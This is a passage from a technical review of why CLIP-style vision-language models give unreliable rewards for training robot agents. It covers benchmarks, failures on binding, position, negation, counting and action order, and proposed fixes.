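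GPT-4 sorted the differences into nine visual patterns. The researchers then built a second benchmark, MMVP-VLM, to test contrastive models directly. It has 15 pairs of images for each pattern and a short sentence for each image. A model passes a pair if it matches both sentences to the right images. Guessing passes a quarter of the pairs on average, or 3.75 out of 15. A reward model's task is similar, since it also compares images under a fixed sentence.

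The benchmark dates from January 2024, but Wang and colleagues reran it in October 2026. The table gives the number of pairs passed by two original CLIP models and by SigLIP, a later contrastive model from Google.

| Visual pattern (15 pairs each) | CLIP ViT-B/16 | CLIP ViT-L/14 | SigLIP SO400M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation and direction | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Presence of specific features | 0 | 2 | 3 |
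| State and condition | 4 | 3 | 8 |
| Quantity and count | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Position and relations | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Colour and appearance | 3 | 8 | 10 |
| Structure and physical characteristics | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Text | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Viewpoint and perspective | 3 | 2 | 9 |
| All 135 pairs | 17 (13%) | 24 (18%) | 53 (39%) |

SigLIP is clearly better overall, but it fails on most pairs and does no better than guessing on orientation, specific features, position and text. Differences within a single row mean little because each pair accounts for almost seven percentage points of the score.

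ViT-L/14 scores low partly because the researchers built the original set from pairs that this model encodes almost identically. They did not select pairs this way for the other encoders, so the comparison favours those encoders. The benchmark also does not measure how common such pairs are among ordinary images, let alone among the frames an agent produces. It does show that a CLIP model can miss differences that people notice easily.

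Size alone did not fix this in the original tests. The largest model that *Eyes Wide Shut?* examined, EVA02 with 5 billion parameters, passed 33% of the pairs, while SigLIP passed 38% with fewer than 0.9 billion. The researchers concluded that larger networks and more training data helped with only two patterns, colour and state. Higher resolution did not help much either. SigLIP scored 37.8% at 224 pixels and 37.0% at 384, so shrinking these photographs was probably not the main obstacle. Shrinking could matter more when a robot's hand covers only a few pixels.

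Retraining existing encoders has brought moderate gains. Wang and colleagues trained the image encoder of ViT-L/14 for one more pass over about 3 million captioned images, using DINOv2 to guide its learning of visual structure. Its score rose from 18% to 24% on average over three runs, which is still about the level of guessing. They cite reported scores of 32% and 33% for GenHancer and un2CLIP, two methods that use image-generating models during training. But un2CLIP also reduced accuracy at naming objects in ImageNet from 75.5% to 62.4%, a serious drawback for a reward model that also has to recognise the right object.

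*Guiding Diffusion-based Reconstruction with Contrastive Signals for Balanced Visual Representation* (2026) reports gains for six CLIP-type encoders with a related approach. *VITRIX-CLIPIN* (2025) reports a substantial gain from edited images and long captions. The evidence for copying DINOv2 more directly is mixed. *Kernel-based Unsupervised Embedding Alignment for Enhanced Visual Representation in Vision-language Models* (2025) claims a large improvement, but when Wang and colleagues reran the method on ViT-L/14, the score stayed at about 18%.

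CLIP's image encoder also keeps more of the detail that distinguishes the CLIP-blind pairs than their name suggests. Li and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5, which uses the patch vectors of a CLIP encoder, passed on 50% of the MMVP-VLM pairs, while that encoder passed on 21% by itself. Another generative VLM with the same encoder passed on only 32%, so recovering the detail also depends on the model that reads the patch vectors. A CLIP reward can't use those vectors because it is computed from the summary vector alone.

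### Unfamiliar graphics

The kneeling experiment shows how much a scene's appearance can affect success. With the simulator's original scene and camera, the humanoid knelt successfully in 36% of episodes. When Rocamonde and colleagues changed the colours of the robot and the background to look more realistic, success rose to 91%. Moving the camera as well raised it to 100%. The prompt and the robot's body stayed the same.

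The change in textures made the larger difference. The researchers did not report results for the new camera with the old textures, so the camera's effect in the original scene is unknown. The increase from 91% to 100% could be ordinary variation between training runs.

MountainCar gave a similar result. The prompt was "a car at the peak of the mountain, next to the yellow flag", and the standard version draws the scene as a very simple diagram. The agent did not learn the task in this version because the CLIP reward rose and fell too irregularly. This was mainly a failure of learning, since the reward was still highest at roughly the right place. After the researchers added textures to the car and the mountain and applied goal-baseline regularisation, the reward had much the same shape as the hill, and agents reached the top every time for most regularisation strengths.

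Rocamonde and colleagues suggest that realistic scenes work better because they are closer to CLIP's training images. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) offers support from outside reinforcement learning. The researchers sorted web images into natural ones, which keep fine texture, and "renditions" such as sketches and graphics, which have flat or simplified texture. A CLIP model trained only on the natural images did noticeably worse on renditions. Ordinary CLIP handles drawings well largely because it has trained on many of them. At least 7.9% of the roughly 200 million web images in the study were renditions.

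CLIP's training data therefore includes plenty of flat graphics, but probably few screenshots of a simulated robot kneeling on a plain floor. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) found that training on varied styles can also help with styles absent from the training data, so CLIP may still work to some extent on a simulator's graphics. The 36% success rate in the original scene is consistent with this.

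Realism may not be the only reason the new colours helped, because recolouring a robot and its background can also make the limbs stand out. Testing a scene with strong contrast but unrealistic colours would distinguish between the two explanations. This matters to users because contrast is much easier to add than realism.

### What a single camera hides

Some detail is lost before the image reaches the encoder. A camera turns a three-dimensional scene into a flat picture, and if two states produce the same picture, every VLM must give them the same score. From behind, the robot's torso hides its crossed arms. In the side splits, both legs point along the line of sight of a camera level with one foot, so they look much shorter than they are. The loss of depth may also be why side views helped another humanoid learn to sit on a chair.

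The original camera in the humanoid environment moves with the robot, and Rocamonde and colleagues found that this could make some tasks impossible to judge. They replaced it with a fixed camera that points at the robot from slightly above. The fixed camera still shows crossed arms only while the robot faces it, and a prompt that mentions only the pose doesn't specify which way the robot should face.

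Several cameras can cover more of the scene, but the program then has to combine their scores. Suppose crossing the arms raises the score by 0.02 in the front view and has no effect in three others. Averaging the four views would reduce the margin to 0.005. Taking the highest score would keep the full 0.02 but would also reward a robot whose arms look crossed from one angle when they aren't.

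## Goals that depend on attributes, positions, numbers or negation

Many goals depend on how the words of the prompt fit together, so a frame can show every object the prompt names and still earn the wrong reward. For a robot arm stacking blocks, the goal prompts "the red block on the blue block" and "the blue block on the red block" contain the same words but describe opposite stacks. If the reward reflects only which words match something in the picture, both stacks earn the same reward, and the agent will build whichever is easier.

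Such goals are compositional because their meaning depends on how the words combine. Some require attribute binding, which means matching each property to the right object, as in "a red cube and a blue sphere". Others depend on the relative positions of objects.

A simplified model shows how the reward goes wrong. Suppose the prompt's embedding **p** were just the sum of one vector **w** for each word. Leaving out "the" and the division by vector lengths, a frame with embedding **v**ₛ would score

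$$\mathbf{v}_s\cdot\mathbf{p}=\mathbf{v}_s\cdot\mathbf{w}_{\text{red}}+\mathbf{v}_s\cdot\mathbf{w}_{\text{blue}}+2\,\mathbf{v}_s\cdot\mathbf{w}_{\text{block}}+\mathbf{v}_s\cdot\mathbf{w}_{\text{on}}$$

and the reversed prompt would give the same four terms. With "three cups", frames of three and four cups could differ only in how well they match "three" and "cups" as separate words. With "no cup on the table", the word "cup" would still raise the score of any frame that shows a cup. The word "no" could not reverse this, because it would add the same vector to every sentence. An agent might then earn more by leaving a cup on the table than by clearing it away.

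Researchers call this bag-of-words behaviour. It appears when CLIP compares text embeddings with an image. The text encoder itself takes word order into account and gives different embeddings to sentences with swapped words.

CLIP's training does little to prevent the model from confusing which attribute belongs to which object, because a caption that swaps the colours of two objects rarely appears in the same batch as the original. *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders* (2026) argues that at web scale the training objective barely rewards correct binding or penalises incorrect binding. *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025) cites evidence that a bag-of-words text signal is enough to train a strong image model.

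### How often CLIP picks the right match

In *ReCLIP*, Subramanian, Merrill and colleagues (2022) tested CLIP on spatial relations in computer-generated scenes of coloured spheres, cubes and cylinders. In one version, CLIP chose between two phrases for an image, such as "a blue sphere to the left of a red cylinder" and the same phrase with "right". In the other, it chose between two images for one phrase, which is closer to what a reward model does. A control test replaced one of the objects instead of reversing the relation. The table gives the range of accuracy across six CLIP models; guessing would give 50%.

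| Choice | Relation reversed | Object replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Two phrases for one image | 43–53% | 90–96% |
| Two images for one phrase | 49–52% | 94–97% |

CLIP recognised the objects but was almost completely insensitive to their arrangement. The larger models had no clear advantage, and differences of a few points between models mean little because each test had fewer than 300 examples.

Kang and colleagues ran eight tests of binding, position and negation. The table shows results, in percentages, for two original CLIP models, SigLIP and NegCLIP. Other researchers made NegCLIP by retraining a CLIP model with deliberately altered captions as wrong answers.

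| Test | Guessing | CLIP ViT-B/32 | CLIP ViT-B/16 | NegCLIP | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding: generated shapes (CLEVR-bind) | 25 | 22.2 | 20.2 | 21.8 | 13.3 |
| Binding: natural colours | 50 | 71.3 | 63.1 | 79.2 | 53.6 |
| Binding: properties in photographs | 50 | 61.3 | 61.8 | 72.4 | 48.4 |
| Position: What'sUp | 25 | 31.9 | 30.5 | 33.2 | 26.0 |
| Position: COCO photographs | 50 | 47.0 | 48.9 | 46.1 | 47.4 |
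| Position: Visual Genome photographs | 50 | 47.1 | 51.5 | 47.2 | 51.1 |
| Negation: NegBench, COCO | 25 | 39.2 | 41.5 | 31.4 | 26.3 |
| Negation: NegBench, VOC | 25 | 38.3 | 37.9 | 26.5 | 29.7 |

The position results agree with those of Subramanian and colleagues. The original CLIP models did better than chance in two binding tests, perhaps because real objects have typical colours and properties that can be predicted without binding anything. They did worse than chance on the generated shapes, which have no typical colours.

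Koishigarina and colleagues object to tests like CLEVR-bind because each caption names only one object. If the picture shows a yellow sphere and a red cube, the wrong caption "yellow cube" matches the color of one object and the shape of the other, while the correct caption "yellow sphere" describes only one object. CLIP learned to prefer captions that cover more of the scene. In their own test, the captions describe both objects in full, and CLIP still did little better than guessing. But goal prompts often name only one object. With the goal "a yellow cube", a yellow sphere next to a red cube could score well, so tests like CLEVR-bind, though less fair, may better show how CLIP would behave as a reward model.

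The NegBench questions come from *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025). A language model proposed objects that could plausibly appear in an image but do not. Where the dataset had no object labels, an object detector checked that they were absent. Templates turned the objects into captions that affirm or deny their presence, and a language model reworded the captions. The multiple-choice options differ only in what they affirm or deny.

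The original CLIP models answered only about 40% of questions correctly, though this is better than guessing. *HANCLIP* (2026) reports results separately for questions with affirmative, negative and mixed answers. An average over all three types can make a model look better at negation than it is.

There is less evidence on counting. On the 15 pairs in MMVP-VLM that differ in quantity, the original CLIP models did no better than guessing. These pairs are few and were chosen to be difficult, so they can't be used to estimate how often a goal like "three cups" would fail in a robot's workspace. Kang and colleagues mention counting as another known weakness but leave it out of their analysis.

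They do show that crowded scenes lower similarity scores even when the prompt only names an object. In photographs with labelled objects, the average similarity between a photograph and the names of the objects in it fell as the number of objects rose. Beyond six to eight objects, images of random noise scored about as high. On a cluttered table, a correctly placed cup might therefore add very little to the reward.

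### The 77-token limit

A user might try to overcome this vagueness with a longer prompt, but CLIP's text encoder accepts only 77 tokens, including the start and end markers. If the program cuts off the rest, any condition after that point has no effect on the reward. The nine-word prompts for the humanoid are well under the limit, but a paragraph of conditions for a tidy kitchen could exceed it. Some later variants of CLIP accept 248 tokens.

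Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, measured how much CLIP's score changes when a caption stops matching its image. They edited 22,000 captions, for example by changing a colour, number or spatial word or by adding the end of another image's caption. The median similarity fell only from 0.303 to 0.294. The captions averaged 150 words, and in 43% of them the edit came after CLIP's 77-token limit, so the score stayed the same.

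The limit explains only part of this. The score fell by 0.008 or more for only a quarter of the captions. CLIP could read the change in 57% of all captions, so more than half of the readable changes lowered the score by less than 0.008 or not at all. But a single wrong word matters less in a long caption than in a short one, so the score might change more with a short goal prompt.

### The argument from geometry

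Better data could reduce bag-of-words behaviour if it comes from CLIP's training, but no amount of data would be enough if the cause is CLIP's design, which turns each image and sentence into one vector and compares the two by angle.

*On the Potential of CLIP for Compositional Logical Reasoning* (Brody, 2023) gives an early proof that the limit comes from the geometry of the embedding space. The proof requires a similarity of exactly 1 between an image and every true description, and exactly −1 for every false one. The description "a cat or a dog" is true of both a picture of a cat and a picture of a dog, so the embeddings of both pictures must point in the same direction as the embedding of that description. The embedding of "a cat" must point that way too, because "a cat" is true of the first picture. But "a cat" is false of the second picture, so its embedding must also point the opposite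 way, which is impossible.

A reward only has to score the right frame higher than the wrong one, so its scores don't have to be perfect. Brody leaves open what happens when the requirements are relaxed.

Kang and colleagues set weaker requirements, but argue that even these conflict in their idealised world. A picture of a cube and a sphere must match the word "cube" better than the name of an absent object. A picture of a red cube must be closer to a picture of a blue cube than to a picture of a different object. Two pictures that pair the same colours and objects differently must have different embeddings.

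Their first lemma concerns pictures of two objects. Let **x** and **y** be the embeddings of pictures that show each object alone. The embedding **e** of a picture with both should be close to **x** and **y** and far from the embeddings **z** of all other objects, so they choose the unit vector that maximises

$$\mathbf{e}\cdot\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{e}\cdot\mathbf{y}-\sum_{\text{other objects}}\mathbf{e}\cdot\mathbf{z}$$

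This equals the dot product of **e** with 2**x** + 2**y** minus the sum of all the object vectors. If those vectors are spread evenly in all directions, their sum is about zero, and the best choice is

$$\mathbf{e}=\frac{\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{y}}{|\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{y}|}$$

The embedding of two objects is therefore the sum of their separate embeddings, rescaled to length 1. Extending this rule to more objects may explain the trouble with crowded scenes. If the object vectors are at right angles, the similarity between a scene of *k* objects and each object is 1/√*k*, or 0.71 for two objects and 0.35 for eight. Kang and colleagues do not apply the rule to numbers, but it would also make counting impossible, because adding the same cup vector three or four times gives the same direction, and rescaling removes the difference in length.

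The second lemma adds attributes. Kang and colleagues write the embedding of a red cube as

$$(1-\delta)\,\mathbf{x}+p\,\mathbf{a}$$

where **x** is the cube, **a** is the text embedding of "red", δ is a small number, and *p* keeps the length at 1. The value of *p* depends on how closely the object is associated with the colour. For two objects with equally close associations, *p* is the same. If **y** is the sphere, **b** is "blue" and *q* is the corresponding weight for blue, then a red cube beside a blue sphere has an embedding in the direction of

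$$(1-\delta)(\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{y})+p\,\mathbf{a}+q\,\mathbf{b}$$

A blue cube beside a red sphere gives the same sum. Both scenes would then earn the same reward under every possible prompt.

For positions, the proof uses a picture whose objects have the same location as those in a second picture and the same relation to each other as those in a third. The first picture should be more similar to each of these two than to an unrelated picture. But in the arrangement that Kang and colleagues derive, making it more similar to one makes it less similar to the other by the same amount.

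For negation, Kang and colleagues find that the best embedding of "not a chair" is the exact opposite of "chair". This makes "not a chair" and "not a penguin" as dissimilar as "chair" and "penguin", even though most objects are neither. This conflict does not rule out a working reward for a simple negated goal, because a CLIP reward compares images with a sentence and never compares two sentences. If the embedding of "no cup" pointed directly away from "cup", frames with a cup would correctly get the lowest reward.

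Kang and colleagues also claim more in their abstract than they prove in the paper. They write in the abstract that no CLIP-like space can correctly handle any two of basic content, attribute binding, spatial relations and negation. In the main text, they argue only that a space that handles basic content can't also handle any of the other three. They complete the proofs for spatial relations and negation in the supplement, again assuming that the space handles basic content. The supplement has no proof that, for example, attribute binding and negation conflict with each other. *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* nevertheless repeats the stronger claim.

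### What real embeddings keep

Koishigarina and colleagues trained linear classifiers that named an object's colour correctly almost every time, from either CLIP's image embeddings or its text embeddings. The test scenes used combinations of two coloured objects that did not appear in the training data. If swapped scenes had equal embeddings, no classifier could tell from the embedding which object was red.

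As a check, the researchers trained new encoders to list the colours in a scene without linking them to objects. On the generated shapes, classifiers reached 66% accuracy with the new encoders' image embeddings and 85% with their text embeddings, compared with 96% and 100% with CLIP's. High-dimensional embeddings therefore don't guarantee such high accuracy.

Another experiment tested whether CLIP's image embeddings show if a crowd of green spheres and red cubes also contains a red sphere. The red sphere adds no new colour or shape, so a list of the colours and shapes in the scene would hardly change. A linear classifier on the embeddings was right more than 80% of the time with up to 35 objects in the scene, but CLIP's own accuracy at choosing between captions stayed at chance.

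These results contradict the assumption that "red" adds the same vector to every object and that a scene is the sum of its objects. The vector for redness may depend on the object, or the objects may affect one another's contribution to the scene. In either case, the scene's vector would contain some information about which colour belongs to which object. Kang and colleagues tested deviations from their formula only by adding random noise in a simulation. The swapped scenes then had a similarity of approximately 1, but their requirement is only that the similarity be less than 1.

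The proof also relies on the plain sum, which its conditions do not require. Many embeddings rank a picture's own objects above absent ones, and the plain sum is the best of them by only one measure. Suppose the embedding of the red cube and blue sphere has an extra component of length 0.1, at right angles to everything else, and the embedding of the swapped scene has the same component with the opposite sign. If the two captions have matching components, the correct caption outscores the swapped one by 0.02, and the objects remain just as easy to recognise. Training an encoder to do this for every combination of objects and attributes may be very hard, but the proof does not show that it is impossible.

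*The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders* builds on Kang and colleagues' framework to calculate how far apart the geometry allows the scores of swapped captions to be. If two swapped captions both have a cosine of 1 − δ with a neutral sentence that leaves the pairing open, their scores can differ by at most 2√(2δ). For a cosine of 0.995, this limit is 0.2, about half of CLIP's usual range of scores. The text encoders of 18 deployed models placed swapped captions only about 25–35% as far apart as their limits allowed. The paper therefore attributes the failure to the training objective and the way the encoders represent pairings. *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (2026) also argues that one space can represent both single concepts and whole objects, and attributes the failure to the complicated way concepts combine into objects.

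Koishigarina and colleagues tested whether they could repair the comparison alone. They kept both encoders frozen and trained one matrix **A**, which changes the score from **v** · **p** to **v** · **Ap**. The training included captions with swapped colours as wrong answers. On new combinations of the generated objects, CLIP's accuracy at choosing the right caption rose from 50–58% to 94–97%. Retraining the encoders raised it to 100%.

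For a fixed goal prompt, **Ap** is a vector, so the repaired score ranks frames exactly as cosine similarity to that vector would. The score can therefore handle attribute binding in these scenes with single vectors, which contradicts the broadest reading of the impossibility claim.

Kang and colleagues report that retraining CLIP or adding a learned scorer left accuracy on the What'sUp position test at about 25%, the same as guessing. But Koishigarina and colleagues raised CLIP's accuracy on the same test from 31% to 54% with a matrix trained on spatial examples. The difference may come from the training data. Koishigarina and colleagues trained on half of each benchmark and tested on the other half, while Kang and colleagues trained on synthetic scenes and tested on new images, which is harder. Training the matrix only on attributes did not improve its accuracy on position.

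A harder test held out some pairs of colour and shape, so that a brown cube, for instance, never appeared in training. On this test, the matrix scored 1.29% and a retrained CLIP scored 0.25%. When trained on COCO captions, the matrix reduced zero-shot accuracy at naming ImageNet objects from 56% to 46%.

So single vectors can bind attributes in a limited world of objects and colours. This narrows the impossibility claim to embeddings that are plain sums, which cannot bind attributes. But these repairs did not extend to new pairs, and a user who can write any sentence as a goal will often ask for a pair that the training did not cover.

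### Comparing patches with words

Kang and colleagues' fix compares the text and image in parts instead of reducing each to a single vector. CLIP's encoders compute a vector for each token and each image patch, but the usual score doesn't use most of them. The new method calculates the cosine similarity of every token with every patch and arranges the results in a grid. With 197 image vectors and the maximum of 30 tokens, the grid has 5,910 entries. A small neural network is trained to turn this grid into one score.

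Words like "above" and "not" have no matching patch, so the researchers replace each of their rows with a fixed pattern of random numbers. The network learns what each pattern means from about 20,000 training samples, each containing a correct match and a deliberately wrong one.

The network trained on COCO photographs improved on its base model, CLIP ViT-B/16, in every test. Accuracy rose from 30.5% to 63.7% on What'sUp, from 48.9% to 72.4% on positions in COCO photographs, and from 20.2% to 39.9% on the colours of generated shapes. On the COCO part of NegBench it rose only from 41.5% to 48.6%. Removing the fixed patterns lowered the What'sUp accuracy of a version trained on synthetic images from 62.6% to 48.6%.

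Kang and colleagues did not use this score to train an agent, and it could reward a robot for the wrong arrangement. They treat "in front of" as a synonym of "below" and "behind" as a synonym of "above", because the grid records only where things appear in the flat image. A red block behind a blue one could therefore earn the reward for being above it. The method also needs a pattern for every such word. When a language model added patterns for new words, accuracy on natural captions with two objects swapped rose only from 60.2% to 63.8%. The COCO-trained network was also less accurate than the original CLIP at recognising flowers (43.7% compared with 67.7%).

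### Explicit rules for positions

Another solution is to use CLIP only to find the objects and let ordinary code check how they are arranged. ReCLIP does this for photographs. CLIP scores each region of the picture against phrases such as "the cat", and a program compares the regions' coordinates to decide which one is on the left.

Mahmoudieh, Pathak and Darrell (2022), in *Zero-Shot Reward Specification via Grounded Natural Language*, first used the match score between an image and a sentence directly as the reward. Training with this reward worked for balancing a double pendulum but failed for pushing two pucks together, stacking blocks and placing one block to the right of another. For "a yellow object close to a blue object", the score rose as the objects approached each other, then dropped in the frame where they were closest.

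1. The user lists the noun phrases that goals may contain, such as "red block".
2. For each phrase, the program uses Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of an image that most affect a model's score. It takes the brightest point as the object's position.
3. Hand-written rules turn the positions into sentences. "Yellow block on top of red block" applies if the two are nearly aligned horizontally and the yellow one is higher by less than a set distance.
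4. The program labels images from random movements of the robot arm in this way, and a new CLIP-style model trains on the images and sentences.
5. While the agent learns, the new model compares each frame with the goal sentence and some alternatives. The reward is 1 if the goal sentence scores highest and 0 otherwise.

In simulation, agents trained on this reward did about as well on all three tasks as agents whose reward used the objects' true positions. The comparison was small, with three training runs per task and movement limited to a plane. The researchers also trained one policy to imitate agents on 18 tasks with red, green and yellow blocks. This policy generalised to some extent to a blue block, which was absent from its training tasks. It averaged 22.4 points per episode on 18 tasks involving the blue block, compared with 29.9 on the training tasks and 14.8 for a similar policy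 that received no instructions.

Users have much less freedom in the sentences they can use to describe a goal. The rules cover nine relations, and a user who wants "leaning against" has to write another rule and choose its thresholds. "In front of" requires a second camera, and "inside of" requires an angled view. The reward model also trains on images from the robot's own environment, so despite the paper's title, it is not zero-shot in the sense of using CLIP off the shelf.

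The rules can fail in the same ways as hand-written rewards. A block that the gripper holds just above another satisfies the condition for "on top of", even though it would fall if the gripper let go. Because the program finds only one point for each phrase, it can't count three identical cups. There is also no rule for "no cup", and in an empty scene the program would still treat the brightest point as the cup's position. Mahmoudieh and colleagues leave the pose of objects and their state, such as whether a door is closed, to future work.

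## Goals that depend on actions and their order

A drawer moves through the same positions whether a robot opens or closes it, so a frame with the drawer half open fits "open the drawer" and "close the drawer" equally well. A reward computed from one frame can therefore specify an end state, such as an open drawer, but not the action that produced it.

The end state is often enough to specify a goal. If a drawer starts closed, the agent has to open it to reach a frame that shows it open. But a heated apple looks much like a cold one, so an agent told to heat an apple in a microwave could earn as much reward by holding up a cold one. And if a robot must switch off the power before it opens a panel, the last frame looks the same even if the robot does the steps in the dangerous order.

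### Averaging the frames

To score a whole episode with CLIP, a program can embed many frames and average the embeddings. Suppose a robot has to press a red button and then a blue one, and each button springs back afterwards. Let **r** be the embedding of the frame in which the robot presses red, and **b** that of the frame in which it presses blue. The averages for the right order and the wrong order are

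$$\frac{\mathbf{r}+\mathbf{b}}{2}=\frac{\mathbf{b}+\mathbf{r}}{2}$$

If **r** is (0.8, 0.6) and **b** is (0, 1), both averages are (0.4, 0.8). The text encoder may give "red, then blue" and "blue, then red" different vectors, but the two videos still get the same score for each prompt.

Luan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ORDO*, prove a limit that covers every method that discards the order of the frames. Write *M* for the frames of a video without their order, and suppose that *M* has the same distribution under two labels *c* and *c′*:

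$$P(M\mid c)=P(M\mid c')$$

Seeing *M* then leaves the odds between the two labels unchanged, so no method based on *M* can be right more often than one that always picks the more common label. Playing videos backwards produces such pairs. If every clip of an opening drawer has a reversed copy labelled "closing", a method that ignores order will label half of all the clips correctly on average.

Some sequences do leave evidence of their order in individual frames. If a robot puts a cup in the sink and then turns on the tap, one frame shows the cup under a dry tap. If it turns on the tap first, one frame shows water running into an empty sink. The averages differ, so a sufficiently precise score could tell the two orders apart. But the score would have to reflect which object is in which state, and CLIP often misses such differences.

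### Naming the end state in the prompt

A user can sometimes describe the end state an action produces instead of the action itself. *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* compared four prompt templates for the goal of opening an app on a phone. Two used the verb, "Open [TASK]" and "Open the [TASK] app", where [TASK] is the app's name. The other two described the finished screen, "Screenshot of [TASK]" and "Screenshot of [TASK] on Android". Agents trained on the more descriptive and specific prompts earned more of the true reward.

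The team argues that a description of the successful state helps more than a verb such as "open" because CLIP learned from image captions. Someone who posts a picture of Gmail's inbox might well call it a screenshot, but would be unlikely to caption it "open Gmail". However, the comparison covers only one kind of task, and the wording that avoids the verb also adds information about the scene with "on Android".

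AnySkill similarly rewrote "kick" as a pose with one leg forward. Neither change helps with a goal like "switch off the power, then open the panel", because no single picture shows that the robot took the steps in that order.

### Tasks of one to eight steps

*ViSTa Dataset* (Wybitul, Gunter and colleagues, 2024) tested whether VLMs could judge such tasks, using more than 4,000 videos with step-by-step descriptions. Over 3,000 show a virtual home, more than 900 show real scenes, and 53 come from the game Minecraft. Level 1 tasks have one action, such as opening a door, and level 8 tasks have eight. Most of the longer virtual-home videos are short clips joined together, so objects or backgrounds sometimes jump.

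The researchers grouped the videos into small sets, each testing one ability. A model scores a video against every description in the set, and the description with the highest score counts as its answer. The researchers standardised the scores for each description before comparing them, which greatly improved the results.

CLIP's score was the cosine similarity between a description's embedding and the average embedding of 32 frames. ViCLIP, a smaller contrastive model built for video, embedded eight frames together. GPT-4o, a generative VLM from OpenAI, received 16 frames in order and described each one. In a second conversation, without the frames, it compared its notes with the steps in each description and scored the description from 0 to 5.

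| Ability tested | CLIP | ViCLIP | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising objects | Good | Good | Good |
| Properties, such as on or off | Weaker | Weaker | Good |
| Single actions | Poor | Poor | Acceptable, but weak on complex ones such as heating |
| General sequences | Steady from two to eight steps | Declines as steps are added | Steady from two to eight steps |
| The same steps in different orders | Barely above the baseline | Barely above the baseline | Declines after four steps, to about half its initial score at eight |

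The baseline in the last row always gives the same answer. All three models did better on real videos than on similar ones from the virtual home, especially at recognising actions. In one small comparison, all three correctly named the object picked up in each of nine real videos, but each made at least one mistake on close simulated copies. Agents usually train in simulators, so the lower simulated results are more relevant to rewards.

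CLIP's results on general sequences stay steady, even though averaging discards the order, because of how Wybitul and colleagues built these sets. They took one video and added others that share its first few steps, or none, and then continue with different actions. If only one description mentions a banana, CLIP can pick out that description by recognising a banana anywhere in the 32 frames. Longer videos contain more steps but also more objects to recognise. Giving CLIP more frames improved its results, and even with eight frames it beat ViCLIP, probably because CLIP is the larger model.

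The sets in the last row remove this shortcut. Each normally has three videos with the same steps in different orders. In one, someone puts a fork in the sink, turns on the water and picks up the fork. In another, they pick up the fork, put it back and then turn on the water. Both descriptions mention the fork, the sink and the water, so recognising these objects does not help a model tell the videos apart.

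Sampling may partly explain GPT-4o's decline on these sets. With 16 frames for eight actions, each action gets two frames on average, and a short one may get none. The longer real-world tasks showed no large drop, but those results varied too much to be conclusive.

Other video benchmarks have the same weakness as the general sequences. *What Happens When* (2025) reports that two sizes of the generative model LLaVA-OneVision kept over 82% of their accuracy on nine benchmarks after the researchers shuffled the frames. The researchers suspect that the models infer a likely story from isolated frames. *Seeing the Arrow of Time in Large Multimodal Models* (2025) reports that sensitivity to order differs greatly between benchmarks. A high score on video questions is therefore weak evidence that a model could reward a sequence correctly.

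### Rewards from video encoders

A video encoder processes several frames together, so its embedding can reflect how the scene changes. Sontakke, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *RoboCLIP*, built a reward from S3D, a video-and-text model that had trained on short clips of people doing everyday activities. Their program records an episode of 128 steps, keeps 32 frames and embeds them as one vector **z**ᵛ. It embeds the task description as **z**ᵈ and gives the agent

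$$r(t)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{before the last step}\\ \mathbf{z}^d\cdot\mathbf{z}^v & \text{at the last step}\end{cases}$$

A single reward for 128 steps can in principle depend on the order of the agent's actions, but the agent has to find out by trial and error which actions raised it.

The task description can be a sentence or a video of someone doing the task. With sentences such as "robot closing green drawer", simulated robot arms learned to close a drawer, close a door and press a button. They earned more than twice the true reward of agents trained on one demonstration with either of two imitation methods. On harder tasks, such as pushing a coffee cup or opening a tap, the arm sometimes approached the object but did not finish the task. Further training on a single demonstration that included the robot's actions improved performance by about 200%.

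Demonstration videos worked where sentences were less suitable. In a simulated kitchen that looked unlike S3D's training clips, Sontakke and colleagues described each task with one video, and the robot learned to move a kettle and open two cabinets. It also copied the style of the demonstrations. One video showed a twirling wrist. The robot missed the handle but used the same twirl to push the door open near its hinge, so the embedding must have contained information about the movement itself, which the task's name would not have specified.

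They also tried specifying the task of closing a drawer by taking the embedding of a video of a robot pressing a button, subtracting the text embedding of "red button" and adding that of "green drawer". This worked better than the sentence alone. As in Cui and colleagues' experiments with goal pictures, comparing visual embeddings with each other seems more reliable than comparing them with text.

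When the researchers replaced S3D with CLIP and scored only the last frame, the agent got no useful signal. They attribute this to the missing motion information, but CLIP was also trained on different data. The tasks specified by a sentence all have visible end states, so success on them doesn't show that S3D can tell one order of steps from another. The researchers also used the true reward to choose the best saved policy, which a user with only a sentence describing the task could not do. *RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) later used the text version as a baseline. Its own method, which learns from a generative VLM's comparisons of images, did better.

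ViCLIP's results on reordered steps show that accepting video does not by itself make an encoder sensitive to order. Sensitivity also depends on how the frames are combined and how the model is trained. *Chirality in Action* (2025) tests pairs such as opening and closing a door, and found that averaging frame features worked noticeably worse than methods that keep their order. *Adapting MLLMs for Nuanced Video Retrieval* (2025) tests searches such as "opening door" on a collection that holds only videos of opening and closing doors, and its adapted models always did better than the models they started from.

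*Teaching Time Without Losing General Retrieval* (2026) measures how much of the gain from such training over the original model depends on frame order. This part is half the difference between the gain on normal clips and the gain on reversed clips. It made up 77% and 78% of the gain on two sets of opposite actions, and shuffling the frames removed the gain.

### Order in the models of 2026

GPT-4o's results no longer represent the strongest models. *EvOrderBench* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave models four or six frames from real videos of people handling objects and asked which of two actions came first. In about half the cases, the frames were not enough to determine the order, so the right answer was "unclear". The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

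| Model | Frames show the order | Frames do not show the order |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 97.7 | 96.9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 96.8 | 91.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, with reasoning | 95.0 | 83.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, without reasoning | 77.0 | 69.5 |
| MiniCPM-V4.7 | 93.9 | 21.6 |

The best closed models can therefore almost always tell which of two actions came first when the frames show both, and the best open models are nearly as accurate. ViSTa's longest tasks have eight actions, and these are harder because one mistake can make the whole sequence wrong.

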